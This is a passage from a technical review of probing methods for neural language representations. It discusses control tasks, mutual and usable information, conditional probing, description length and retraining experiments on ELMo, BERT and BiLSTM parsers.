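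Results from untrained networks also weaken the case for locating part of speech in the first layer. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, a classifier predicted part of speech with 93.7% accuracy from the first layer of an untrained two-layer LSTM and 90.5% from the second. The first layer can therefore score higher because of the architecture alone.

From the first layer to the second, a linear probe's accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the real task and by 6.0 on the control task, so selectivity rises only because the control accuracy falls more. This doesn't show that the second layer represents part of speech better, since a layer could become more selective just by losing information about the word's identity, without gaining any about its class. The result removes a reason for preferring the first layer without giving a strong reason to prefer the second.

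The dependency results are mixed. With Hewitt and Liang's simplest dependency probe, the second layer was slightly less selective than the first (6.2 against 6.7), although they describe it as more selective with every probe. Its accuracy was also more than five points lower. The first layer's lead is therefore harder to dismiss on dependencies.

Hewitt and Liang did not run control tasks on ELMo's character layer, so their results don't cover the comparison between static and token vectors. A static vector would probably score high on the control task because it is the same every time the word occurs. Its selectivity would then be low even if it contained a lot of grammatical information. Subtracting control accuracy could therefore exaggerate the contribution of context, although ignoring memorisation can hide that contribution.

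### Objections to control tasks

Hewitt and Liang ask whether a successful probe shows that the vectors encode linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject this distinction. They argue that probing should estimate how much information a vector contains about a property, and that a weaker probe only gives a worse estimate. They recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. Instead of random labels, they propose a control function, which degrades the vector in a known way, for example by replacing a token vector with a word-type vector.

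Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original distinction. They measure a probe by its average loss, which is lower when it gives the correct labels higher probabilities, and split the loss into three parts:

$$H(p, q) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label $T$ before the probe receives the vector $R$, and is the same for all vectors. $I(T;R)$ is how much the vector reduces that uncertainty. The last term measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities $q$ are from the true ones $p$. The loss can therefore be low for either of Hewitt and Liang's two reasons: the vector is informative, or the probe fits the task well. Token vectors could have a lower loss than type vectors because they contain more information or because the probe fits them better.

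Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent, and Belinkov repeats this conclusion in a review of probing. The evidence is weak because the derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the vectors. If they were, no probe could beat chance on the control task, but Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 71.2%.

The experiments don't settle the question either. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by selectivity and by the control-function criterion. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this high agreement because two rankings by the same criterion, one using accuracy and the other loss, have similarly low correlations of 0.06 to 0.18. But correlations this low suggest that all these rankings are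 very noisy.

Another objection is that control accuracy depends heavily on the vectors as well as on the probe. Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe can learn a control task, since no network has been trained on the random labels. But Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran the same probes on a trained GPT-2, a transformer language model, and on a copy with random weights. On the control task, a probe with hidden layers scored 69.6% with the trained network and 45.7% with the random one.

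Hewitt and Liang's own data show the opposite effect, with the untrained BiLSTM giving the highest control scores. Their network kept ELMo's trained character layer, while Li and colleagues randomised everything, which may explain the difference. In both cases, control accuracy shows how easily a particular probe can recognise words from a particular set of vectors. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers depends only on this weaker interpretation.

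Control accuracy also measures how much a probe can memorise when there is no pattern to learn. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* notes that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns when they can, so a probe may memorise much less when the labels are real. Two results are consistent with this. A probe with a hidden layer recalled over 90% of random tags from ELMo, but in the Czech system such a probe was only 1.6 points better on seen than on unseen words when trained on token vectors with plenty of data. The comparison is rough because the networks and languages differ.

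Another way to deal with memorisation is to keep the real labels and remove the test items that a probe could have memorised. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, report that 97.11% of the part-of-speech items in the Penn Treebank test set are open to memorisation. This figure is probably the share of test items whose word occurred with the correct tag at least once in training. It is very unlikely to be the accuracy of a table of counts, because Zhang and Bowman's table reached 89.9% on the same treebank.

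On a treebank of English web text, removing such items lowered a linear probe's score from about 94% to 79.7% for the transformer BERT, and from about 63% to 25.9% for a randomly initialised copy. The random network was bound to do badly, because the remaining items are those for which a remembered label is missing or wrong. The trained network's score on these items can't come from recalling the word's tag, so it is a useful test of what else the network's vectors contain.

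Belinkov points out that control tasks are also hard to extend beyond properties of single words. Transitivity, for example, depends on the clause. Assigning each verb a random label would test whether a probe can memorise verbs, but not whether it can memorise combinations of a verb and the words around it.

### Neighbouring words in the token vector

When the probe memorises words, it mostly helps static vectors, so sentence context seems less important than it is. With token vectors, the probe can make the recurrent layer look more capable than it is. The layer may only pass on which words are nearby, as an untrained network can, while the probe learns the grammar itself. For transitivity, a trace in the verb's vector of *them* as the next word would be enough for the probe to predict an object.

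In such a case, we can still conclude that the information came from the sentence through the BiLSTM, but not that the BiLSTM computed the property, because the probe may have done so.

Kunz and Kuhlmann measured how well probes can identify neighbouring words from a single ELMo vector. They trained probes with 64 hidden units on about 43,000 examples, with 8,282 possible answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

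| Vectors | Previous word | Next word | Two words away | Three words away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character layer | 11.3 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| First recurrent layer | 43.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| Second recurrent layer | 34.9 | 33.7 | 15.9 | 10.1 |

The character layer contains no information about the rest of the sentence, so its scores show how often a neighbour can be guessed from the word alone. For adjacent words, the score rises from about 12% in the character layer to 44% in the first recurrent layer. Kunz and Kuhlmann consider these figures conservative because a guess counts as wrong even if it is a similar word, such as another form of the same verb, that would help a probe almost as much as the correct one.

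Their context-only hypothesis is that a probe uses no information except the identity of the neighbouring words. They argue that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure in token vectors should first be able to reject this hypothesis, and that the usual baselines are not enough to do so. Control tasks and random type vectors test only memory for single words. Static vectors contain no information about a token's neighbours in the sentence, so beating them does not rule out the hypothesis. Untrained networks are the best baseline because they also mix in neighbouring words, but a trained network may preserve different parts of the context, or preserve them in a form that is easier for the probe to use.

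The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs. Their vectors are the best for identifying neighbouring words but worse than those of trained language models for predicting grammar. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that trained vectors may contain less exact but more useful information about the neighbours. The disagreement is then partly about definitions, because a vector that indicates that the next word is an article, but not which one, already contains a grammatical generalisation. Kunz and Kuhlmann themselves describe a continuum between vectors that merely help a probe learn a task and vectors that represent linguistic structure directly.

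Kunz and Kuhlmann also examined the idea that a probe should need few examples if the network has already extracted most of the information the probe needs. They trained probes to label the dependency between two words, using between 64 and about 5,000 examples. With all the examples, the first recurrent layer scored 85.7% and the character layer 72.7%. With fewer, the result depended on the size of the vectors. ELMo's character vectors have half as many numbers as its token vectors, and at their normal size they scored lower at every number of examples. When each character vector was joined to a copy of itself, which adds no information, the character layer scored higher with up to 2,048 examples.

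The copying hardly changed the final score, so it probably just made the probe learn faster. The token vectors in the parser of de Lhoneux and colleagues were longer than its static vectors, but the probes had at least 6,000 training verbs for transitivity, so the extra length may have mattered little. However, the extra numbers in those token vectors are not copies, so they could still have raised the probe's score.

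Small training sets, which helped to distinguish trained from untrained networks, therefore don't make the difference between static and token vectors any clearer. Zhang and Bowman's scores for supertags are consistent with this. The language model's best recurrent layer scored 21.1 points higher than its type vectors with all the labelled data, and 16.4 points higher with 1% of it.

ELMo's first recurrent layer is best for identifying both adjacent words and part of speech, which often depends on an adjacent word. Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore propose that the layers may differ mainly in how much nearby or distant context they retain, without any layer specialising in word classes or syntax as such.

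Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, studied what information each token vector contains about the other words in the sentence. They generated sentences with a fixed pattern, such as "The lawyer questioned the judge", and trained probes on one position at a time. For example, a probe was trained to predict from the vector of *questioned* whether the subject was singular or plural. Each task had 4,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences.

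The design excludes static information about the target word. In the tests of subject number, all verbs were in the past tense, so *questioned* had the same form after *lawyer* and *lawyers*. As a check, Klafka and Ettinger ran the same probes on GloVe type vectors. The probes performed at chance for every position except the target word, so any success with the token vector of another word had to depend on information the network had moved between positions.

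Using ELMo's second layer, the test classifier could predict the subject's number and animacy well from every word in the sentence, though less well from the object. It could predict the subject's gender from the verb and the words after it, but oddly less well from the subject noun itself. Words before the object also carried information about it. The classifier could recover the object's number from nearly every position, and its animacy from the verb and the article before it.

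The verb's vector contained the subject's number, even though the verb's own form did not show it. By contrast, probes of the parser of de Lhoneux and colleagues found no information about agreement in the vectors of main verbs that follow an auxiliary, and only a little about transitivity in those of nearby punctuation marks. The two networks had different tasks, and Klafka and Ettinger's very uniform sentences may also have made the information easier to find. Still, recurrent layers clearly can spread a word's properties widely, so a property found in a verb's token vector need not be one that the network computed specifically for the verb.

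Klafka and Ettinger tested whether the vectors contained these properties or only the words themselves by training probes to pick the subject out of 30 possible nouns. With ELMo, the probes did fairly well on the vectors for the subject and the verb, but much worse on those for the second article and the object, where subject number and animacy remained easier to recover. When Klafka and Ettinger inserted extra words, as in "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge", the main patterns persisted, although ELMo's object vectors contained markedly less information about subject number.

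This suggests that ELMo passes on general features of a word further than it passes on the word's identity, which counts against the context-only hypothesis. However, choosing between singular and plural is easier than choosing among 30 nouns, and a faint trace of the noun could be enough for the first but not the second. Each task used only 100 target words, and Klafka and Ettinger do not describe keeping separate nouns for testing, so a probe might have memorised which traces went with plural nouns. Testing on new nouns, as Bisazza and Tump did in French, would make that explanation much less likely.

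## What a difference in accuracy says about information

Pimentel and colleagues regard probing as a way to estimate how much information a vector contains about a property, so they recommend the most accurate probe available. Under a mild assumption, a word's token vector contains at least as much information as its static vectors, for any network and any property. Yet accuracy is often lower for token vectors than for static ones, by 13 points for agreement in the parser of de Lhoneux and colleagues. Either the assumption is wrong for such networks, or accuracy measures something other than the amount of information.

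### Information and computation

Entropy measures uncertainty about a label $T$ in bits:

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t) \log_2 p(t)$$

Two equally common tags have an entropy of 1 bit. If one tag covers 90% of the words and the other 10%, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because guessing the common tag usually works. The mutual information between the label and a vector $R$ is the amount by which knowing the vector reduces this uncertainty:

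$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

The mutual information between a vector and its label is zero if the two are independent, and equals the label's entropy, $H(T)$, if the vector determines the label. The definition doesn't limit how much computation is needed to work out the label from the vector.

According to a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, no function $f$ of a vector can contain more information about the label than the vector does:

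$$I(T; f(R)) \leq I(T;R)$$

Computation can lose information but cannot add any. A BiLSTM computes its token vectors from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. This alone doesn't show whether a word's token vector contains more or less of that information than its static vector, because the BiLSTM combines the static vectors of all the words and could lose some of what the word's own static vector contained.

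Pimentel and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every token vector is unique, so that no two sentences, and no two positions in a sentence, ever produce the same one. In that case a table could in principle list every possible token vector together with the word it belongs to. The word $W$ is then a function of the token vector, and its static vector $e(W)$ is a function of the word. Applying the inequality twice gives

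$$I(T;R) \geq I(T;W) \geq I(T;e(W))$$

The table could also list the whole sentence and the word's position in it. A single token vector would then contain exactly as much information about the label as the entire sentence.

The argument applies to every recurrent layer of ELMo, and equally to an untrained network, provided that the vectors are unique. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that perfect probes would reveal a property of language, how much information the sentence adds to the word, but nothing about the network. Asking which recurrent layer has the most information about part of speech would be pointless, because they would all have the same amount.

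### Whether a BiLSTM keeps sentences apart

Pimentel and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that there are infinitely more possible real-valued vectors than sentences, so two sentences have essentially no chance of getting exactly the same vector. They set aside the limited precision with which computers store numbers. A token vector in the parser of de Lhoneux and colleagues has 250 numbers. At 32 bits per number, it can take at most $2^{8000}$ values, so some of the unlimited number of possible sentences must share a vector. But a sentence of 20 words from a vocabulary of 30,000 takes only about 300 bits to specify, so 8,000 bits are more than enough to give every sentence of ordinary length its own vector.

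An LSTM may not use this room. Its forget gate multiplies the contents of the cell by numbers below 1. MacKay, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Reversible Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that this destroys information when the computer stores a fixed number of digits. Multiplying by one half, for example, discards the last binary digit. They also built recurrent networks that could not forget anything, and these predicted words worse than even simple recurrent networks did. A network that never forgets has to store everything it has read, which soon exhausts its capacity.

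Good language models therefore discard some digits. They can still keep sentences distinct, because two cells that lose their last digits can differ in the earlier ones.

In *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, Merrill (2019) studied an idealised LSTM whose gates are always fully open or fully shut. At each word, a cell entry is kept or reset to zero, then changed by at most one. After $n$ words it has one of at most $2n+1$ values, so $k$ entries together have at most $(2n+1)^k$ combinations. The number of possible sentences grows faster than this, so the network must eventually confuse some of them. With the parser's 125 entries per direction and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, possible sentences outnumber the combinations at just under 60 words. Confusion could begin sooner, because the number of combinations is only an upper bound, or later, because real gates take intermediate values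 and, as Merrill warns, trained networks can behave in ways the analysis excludes. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss (2018) found that simple recurrent networks are more limited than LSTMs at finite precision, with a fixed number of states however long the input.

The evidence for uniqueness is much better for transformers. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that a left-to-right transformer gives different texts different final vectors, unless its weights fall in a set that random initialisation and ordinary training have zero probability of reaching. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of texts in several models and found no duplicates. Rounding can still cause duplicates. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025), none appeared when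 the vectors had 8 bits per number, but some appeared in the deepest layers at 4 bits.

The proof does not cover LSTMs. However, LSTMs are also built from very smooth functions, the property the proof relies on, so a similar result seems likely for them in exact arithmetic. That result would not show how rounding affects a cell state that the forget gate shrinks at every step.

The assumption is false in one common case. Systems that use only type vectors usually give all rare words the same vector, so two sentences that differ only in their rare words have identical token vectors. The token vectors therefore lose information about the sentence, but they lose nothing that was in the type vectors, which are also identical for those words.

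Exact duplicates are probably rare in a BiLSTM for sentences of ordinary length, although none of these studies looked for them in a trained one.

### Why accuracy can still fall

If the token vectors are unique, the best possible classifier could identify the verb from its token vector and then work out the agreement from the verb's letters, so it would be at least as accurate with the token vector as with the character vector. The fall in accuracy in the parser would then mean only that agreement had become harder for the probe to extract. The parser would filter out agreement in the strict sense only if some singular and plural verbs had the same token vector.

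However, the strict sense is not very useful here. Suppose that two token vectors differ only in the last stored digit of one number. Mutual information counts that difference in full, but the small network that reads the vectors in the parser could hardly use it, so the information would be effectively lost.

An increase in accuracy is just as ambiguous, because it can reflect both information that the sentence adds and facts about the verb that the BiLSTM has made easier to extract.

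### A static control in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless tried to estimate how much information context adds. They define the gain as

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $c$ is a control function that replaces the token vector with a static vector for the same word. Since the true conditional entropies are unknown, they substituted the losses of two trained probes. Each loss exceeds the true entropy by however much the probe's predictions miss the true probabilities, so the estimated gain is wrong by the difference between the two excesses.

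The token vectors came from multilingual BERT. One control used fastText, which provides static vectors learned from plain text using words and their letter sequences. The other used random vectors that the probe adjusted during training, so they initially contained only the word's identity. Each estimate comes from the best of 50 probes trained with different settings. The table gives the estimated gains in bits.

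| Language | Labelled training words | Part of speech, gain over fastText | Part of speech, gain over word identity | Dependency labels, gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | −0.06 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
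| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | −0.11 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | −0.00 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | −0.13 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

BERT beat fastText on part of speech in only five of the eleven languages. It did better in all eleven on dependency labels, which depend more on the sentence, but the gain was at most 12% of the total uncertainty about the label. Pimentel and colleagues infer that the word alone nearly determines its part of speech, which makes part of speech a poor property for studying context.

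That is probably true, but the negative values weaken the evidence. If the vectors are unique, the true gain can't be below zero, so the estimate for Turkish must be wrong by at least 0.13 bits. An error of that size could easily account for the gain of 0.02 in Czech.

The estimated gain also depends on which control is used. Both fastText and random vectors identify the word, so in principle they contain practically the same information. In Finnish, however, the estimated gain is 0.6 bits higher over random vectors than over fastText, which is more than BERT's lead over fastText in any language on either task. This is probably because many Finnish test words are missing from the training data. A probe can guess the tag of a new word from its fastText vector, because similar words have similar vectors, but it has learned nothing about the word's random vector. The experiment thus measured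 how easily probes could learn to extract information from a limited number of examples. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and call for a formal definition of "ease of extraction".

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed a measure that could serve this purpose. They restrict the classifiers to a stated family $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve:

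$$H_\mathcal{V}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](T)\right]$$

Here $f[R](T)$ is the probability that classifier $f$ gives to the correct label after receiving the vector. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty for this family:

$$I_\mathcal{V}(R \to T) = H_\mathcal{V}(T) - H_\mathcal{V}(T \mid R)$$

Usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information if the family includes every possible function. With a smaller family, computation can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The encrypted text determines the original, so both have the same mutual information with the topic of the message. But a program that analyses ordinary language can predict the topic only from the decrypted text, so decryption creates usable information.

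Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) puts it more carefully, saying that processing creates no new information in the original sense but makes the existing information more usable, so the inequality still holds. The measure is still in use. For example, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies it to compare representations.

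In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) used this theory to answer Pimentel and colleagues, who had concluded that probing makes little sense as a way to study networks. Hewitt and colleagues concluded instead that mutual information is the wrong thing to estimate. A system that gave every sentence its own serial number would have as much mutual information with any grammatical property as BERT does, although the numbers would be useless in practice.

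A probe's loss on held-out data estimates how much information probes of its family can use, so it makes sense to ask where a property becomes available to them. These probes may be able to use more of the information about agreement in the character vector than in the token vector, even if both vectors contain all of it.

The answer then depends on the family, and the theory does not specify which one to choose. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice as a hypothesis about the form in which a network encodes a property. For a parser's token vectors, one reasonable choice is the kind of small network that takes them as input when the parser selects its next step. That choice is harder to justify for the static vectors, because the parser feeds those to a BiLSTM, which may be able to extract much more from them than a small probe can.

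### Baselined and conditional probing

The experiments on parsers and translation systems all subtract one score from another. Hewitt and colleagues call this baselined probing. With $x_i$ for a word's static vector, $v_i$ for its token vector and Perf for a probe's score on held-out data, the result is

$$\text{Perf}(v_i) - \text{Perf}(x_i)$$

They propose a different comparison, conditional probing, in which both probes receive the static vector:

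$$\text{Perf}([x_i; v_i]) - \text{Perf}([x_i; \mathbf{0}])$$

The first probe reads the static vector and the token vector joined end to end. The second reads the same input with zeros in place of the token vector. The difference in accuracy therefore reflects what the token vector adds to the static vector, and a token vector doesn't score lower for omitting information the static vector already contains.

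If the score is the negative of the loss, baselined probing estimates $I_\mathcal{V}(v_i \to T) - I_\mathcal{V}(x_i \to T)$, while conditional probing estimates

$$I_\mathcal{V}(v_i \to T \mid x_i) = H_\mathcal{V}(T \mid x_i) - H_\mathcal{V}(T \mid x_i, v_i)$$

The two quantities are equal under ordinary mutual information when token vectors are unique, as Pimentel and colleagues proved for their gain. Adding the static vector makes no difference in this case because a perfect classifier could recover it from the token vector. A limited probe may not be able to, so adding the static vector can change its results substantially.

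A constructed example shows how different the two can be. Suppose 100 tokens have two equally common tags, and the identity of the word gives the right tag for 90 of them. Suppose also that the contextual vector contains the correct tag for the other 10 tokens and no information about the tags of the 90.

| What the probe receives | Correct tags out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Static vector | 90 |
| Contextual vector | about 55 |
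| Both vectors | 100 |

With the contextual vector alone, the probe gets the 10 exceptions right and guesses the other 90, of which about 45 are correct, for a total of 55. Baselined probing gives 55 − 90 = −35, as if context had reduced accuracy. Conditional probing gives 100 − 90 = +10, because adding the contextual vector corrects all 10 mistakes made with the static vector alone. A linear probe can achieve this by giving the contextual vector more weight than the static one, so that the contextual vector determines the prediction whenever it contains a tag.

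If every word has its usual tag nine times out of ten, the static vector leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the tag. The contextual vector alone provides only 0.1 bits of information, but it removes all the remaining uncertainty when the probe has both vectors. Even an empty contextual vector is then informative, because it means that the usual tag is correct.

With conditional probing, de Lhoneux and colleagues could also have used the type and character vectors together as a baseline, which their study lacked. The gain on transitivity over that baseline would measure what the token vector adds to everything a probe of that kind can extract from the word itself.

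Like the weighted sum of ELMo's layers, the method cannot show a loss, so the parser's drop in agreement would appear as a gain of zero or slightly more.

A positive result also doesn't necessarily mean that the information came from the sentence. If the recurrent layer only converts a noun's gender into a simpler form, as may have happened in the French systems of Bisazza and Tump, conditional probing with a linear probe would make the gender look like new information. A stronger probe might avoid this mistake if it could extract the gender from the type vector.

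### ELMo's layers after conditioning on the word

Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo with linear probes on English text, using the character layer as the baseline. The table gives usable information in bits.

| Property | Baselined, first recurrent layer | Baselined, second | Conditional, first | Conditional, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 coarse tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
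| Part of speech, fine English tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment of the sentence | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

On the coarse tags, the gap between the layers shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. The first layer remains ahead, but about half of its lead came from information already available in the character layer. Hewitt and Liang suspected something like this when they used control tasks to compare the same two layers. On dependency labels, the gap shrinks less, from 0.18 to 0.13 bits, so most of the first layer's lead there does not depend on how well it preserves the word.

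The conditional score minus the baselined score is the amount of usable information the character layer would add to each recurrent layer. For the coarse tags, this is 0.02 bits in the first layer and 0.04 in the second, and for dependency labels it is 0.01 and 0.06. The second layer has therefore lost more of what a linear probe could extract from the word alone, which conditional probing by itself would not show.

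In theory, a conditional score cannot be lower than the baselined one, because a probe that receives both vectors can ignore the static one. In the first layer's results for sentiment, however, it is 0.01 lower because of rounding or imperfect estimation. A gap of 0.02 between layers is not much larger than that, so it needs some caution.

The effect was clearer in RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve contextual layers above a layer of static vectors. Baselined probing suggested that information about part of speech declines in the later layers. When Hewitt and colleagues conditioned on the static layer, they found that only the part of this information already available from the static vectors declines, while the contextual part persists much deeper into the network. Conditioning also reduced the differences between layers for dependency labels, but it changed little for named entities and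 sentiment.

### The effort a probe needs

The definition of usable information assumes that the best probe in the family has been found, however many examples that takes. Voita and Titov include the effort of finding a good probe in their measurement. They imagine one person who has the labels and another who has only the vectors, and ask how many bits the first must send for the second to recover every label. A good probe shortens the message, which then only has to correct the probe's errors and resolve its uncertainty, but the message length must also account for the probe itself.

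They calculate this description length in two ways. The variational code includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights. In the online code, the sender transmits the labels in increasingly large portions. After each portion, the sender and receiver train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use it to compress the next portion. The code is short when the probe learns quickly from the vectors.

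For part of speech on the Penn Treebank, the variational code was 163,000 bits long with ELMo's character layer, 85,000 with the first recurrent layer and 103,000 with the second. The two recurrent layers had nearly equal accuracy, at 97.5% and 97.3%, and repeating the experiment with another random seed reversed their order, but the first layer consistently had the shorter code.

Voita and Titov also ran Hewitt and Liang's control task on the character layer. The probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags needed a much longer code (267,000 bits). A probe can therefore learn even arbitrary facts about words from this layer, but only with a long code. By this measure, a property is located where a probe can learn it with the shortest code.

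The method is less decisive about untrained networks. Voita and Titov describe their two codes as agreeing, and for the trained layers they do. For semantic roles, however, an untrained first layer achieves 57% of the trained layer's saving over the character layer in the variational code but only 9% in the online code. For dependencies it achieves about 70% in both, close to its share of the gain in accuracy. Much of the apparent contribution of context can therefore still come from the architecture, even when researchers measure description length instead of accuracy. Description length is also measured for each layer alone, so a recurrent layer still scores worse for losing what the static vector contains, unless researchers combine the method with conditional probing.

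Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, make the number of labelled examples explicit. They treat the probe as an agent that starts with no knowledge of the task and updates its beliefs after seeing a dataset $d_N$ of $N$ examples. The Bayesian mutual information is the difference between its losses without and with the vector:

$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid d_N) = H_\theta(T \mid d_N) - H_\theta(T \mid R, d_N)$$

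The information a probe gains from a vector is zero when the probe has no training examples. With unlimited examples, it approaches the true mutual information if the probe can represent the true probabilities, and otherwise the usable information for that type of probe. In between, it can be negative, because a probe trained on few examples may learn accidental patterns in the vectors and predict worse than it would without them.

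Pimentel and Cotterell observed this in English dependency labels. With little data, the large contextual vectors of BERT and two related models gave negative information, while fastText's static vectors already helped. With more data, the contextual vectors overtook them. In part-of-speech tagging, random type vectors slowly approached fastText, as the theory predicts for two vectors that both identify the word. On this account, the vector that makes a property most available can change with the number of examples. A static vector may be the better source after a hundred labelled words and a token vector after a hundred thousand, so a comparison at one dataset size does not show which is better at other sizes.

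## Changing the network to test the source and use of information

Accuracy, usable information and description length all describe vectors that a trained network has already computed. The probe plays no part in the network's own task, so it would score the same whether or not the network used the property. Comparing static and token vectors doesn't show whether the network uses a property either, and when both contain it, its source also remains open. De Lhoneux and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that what their parser learns is useful for parsing, since its training included no labels for the probing tasks. But they acknowledge that a network can contain information it does not use.

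Experiments that change the network can test where a property comes from and whether the network uses it. Some researchers retrain the network with a different layer, input or target and see which properties appear or disappear. Others alter the numbers inside a trained network as it runs and see whether its output changes.

### Properties that a network does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained BiLSTMs on a task for which certain properties were useless, then probed for those properties. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless, they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, about 70,000 of 393,000, because a property that never varies cannot help to choose between the answers. They did the same with singular subjects and singular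 objects, and trained comparison networks on equally large samples of ordinary pairs.

The probes predicted each property from the average of the BiLSTM's outputs for a sentence. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give 50%. The networks started from pretrained GloVe vectors or from random type vectors.

| Property | GloVe, ordinary pairs | GloVe, property constant | Random start, ordinary pairs | Random start, property constant |
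|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Making a property useless hardly changed the probes' scores. The probes cannot have achieved this by memorising words, because the relevant words in their test sentences did not occur in their training sentences. Replacing the GloVe vectors with random ones changed the scores far more, by about 19 points for tense. Much of the information the probes found in the BiLSTM's output therefore came from the GloVe vectors, which are static and were trained on a different task.

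The properties were not perfectly constant. Ravichander and colleagues selected the sentences automatically, their labels matched the benchmark's for only 88 to 89% of sentences, and verbs outside the main clause could still vary in tense. An artificial task avoids these problems. The network compared the first letters of two strings made up of *a* and *b*, and half the strings also contained a *c* at a random later position. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less information about the *c* but did equally well on the task.

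A BiLSTM can thus keep a property simply because it was in the input and training did not remove it. Ravichander and colleagues argue that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. If a network performs its task equally well after losing a property, it does not need that property.

### A layer that joins the auxiliary to the main verb

In verb groups such as *has chased*, probes on the parser of de Lhoneux and colleagues could predict agreement from the auxiliary's token vector but not from the main verb's. De Lhoneux and colleagues then retrained the parser with an extra layer, which combines the two words' vectors whenever the parser attaches one to the other. They call this composition. The layer computes

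$$c = \tanh(W[v_h; v_d; r] + b)$$

where $v_h$ is the vector of the head, $v_d$ is the vector of the word being attached to it, and $r$ represents the label and direction of the attachment. Until the first attachment, $c$ is just a copy of the head's token vector. The parser receives both the token vector and $c$, while the probes received only $c$. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four languages.

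| Task and head of the group | Majority baseline | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, main verb | 71.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| Agreement, auxiliary | 71.8 | 81.9 | 77.2 |
| Transitivity, main verb | 59.4 | 85.6 | 82.5 |
| Transitivity, auxiliary | 59.4 | 80.6 | 83.5 |

With the main verb as head, agreement rises 12.8 points over the baseline to 84.6%, close to the 13.7-point gain for one-word verbs. The layer's main new input is the auxiliary's vector, so the agreement information very probably comes from that vector. This supports the earlier conclusion that the BiLSTM does not pass such information on to the main verb.

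Each head gains information about the property that the other word expresses better and loses some about the other property. This may be because $c$ represents two words with as many numbers as the token vector uses for one.

The rise in agreement doesn't show that the layer learned to transfer agreement. Even a layer with random weights would carry part of the auxiliary's vector into $c$, as random recurrent layers did in ELMo. A parser with an untrained composition layer would be a useful comparison.

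Retraining also changes layers other than the new one. In Catalan, the probe scored 91.6% on the main verb's $c$, but only 83.3% on the auxiliary's own token vector in the parser without composition. The retrained BiLSTM may keep more agreement information in the auxiliary's vector because another layer now takes it as input, or composition may make the same information easier to extract. Probing the auxiliary's token vector in the retrained parser would help to decide between these explanations.

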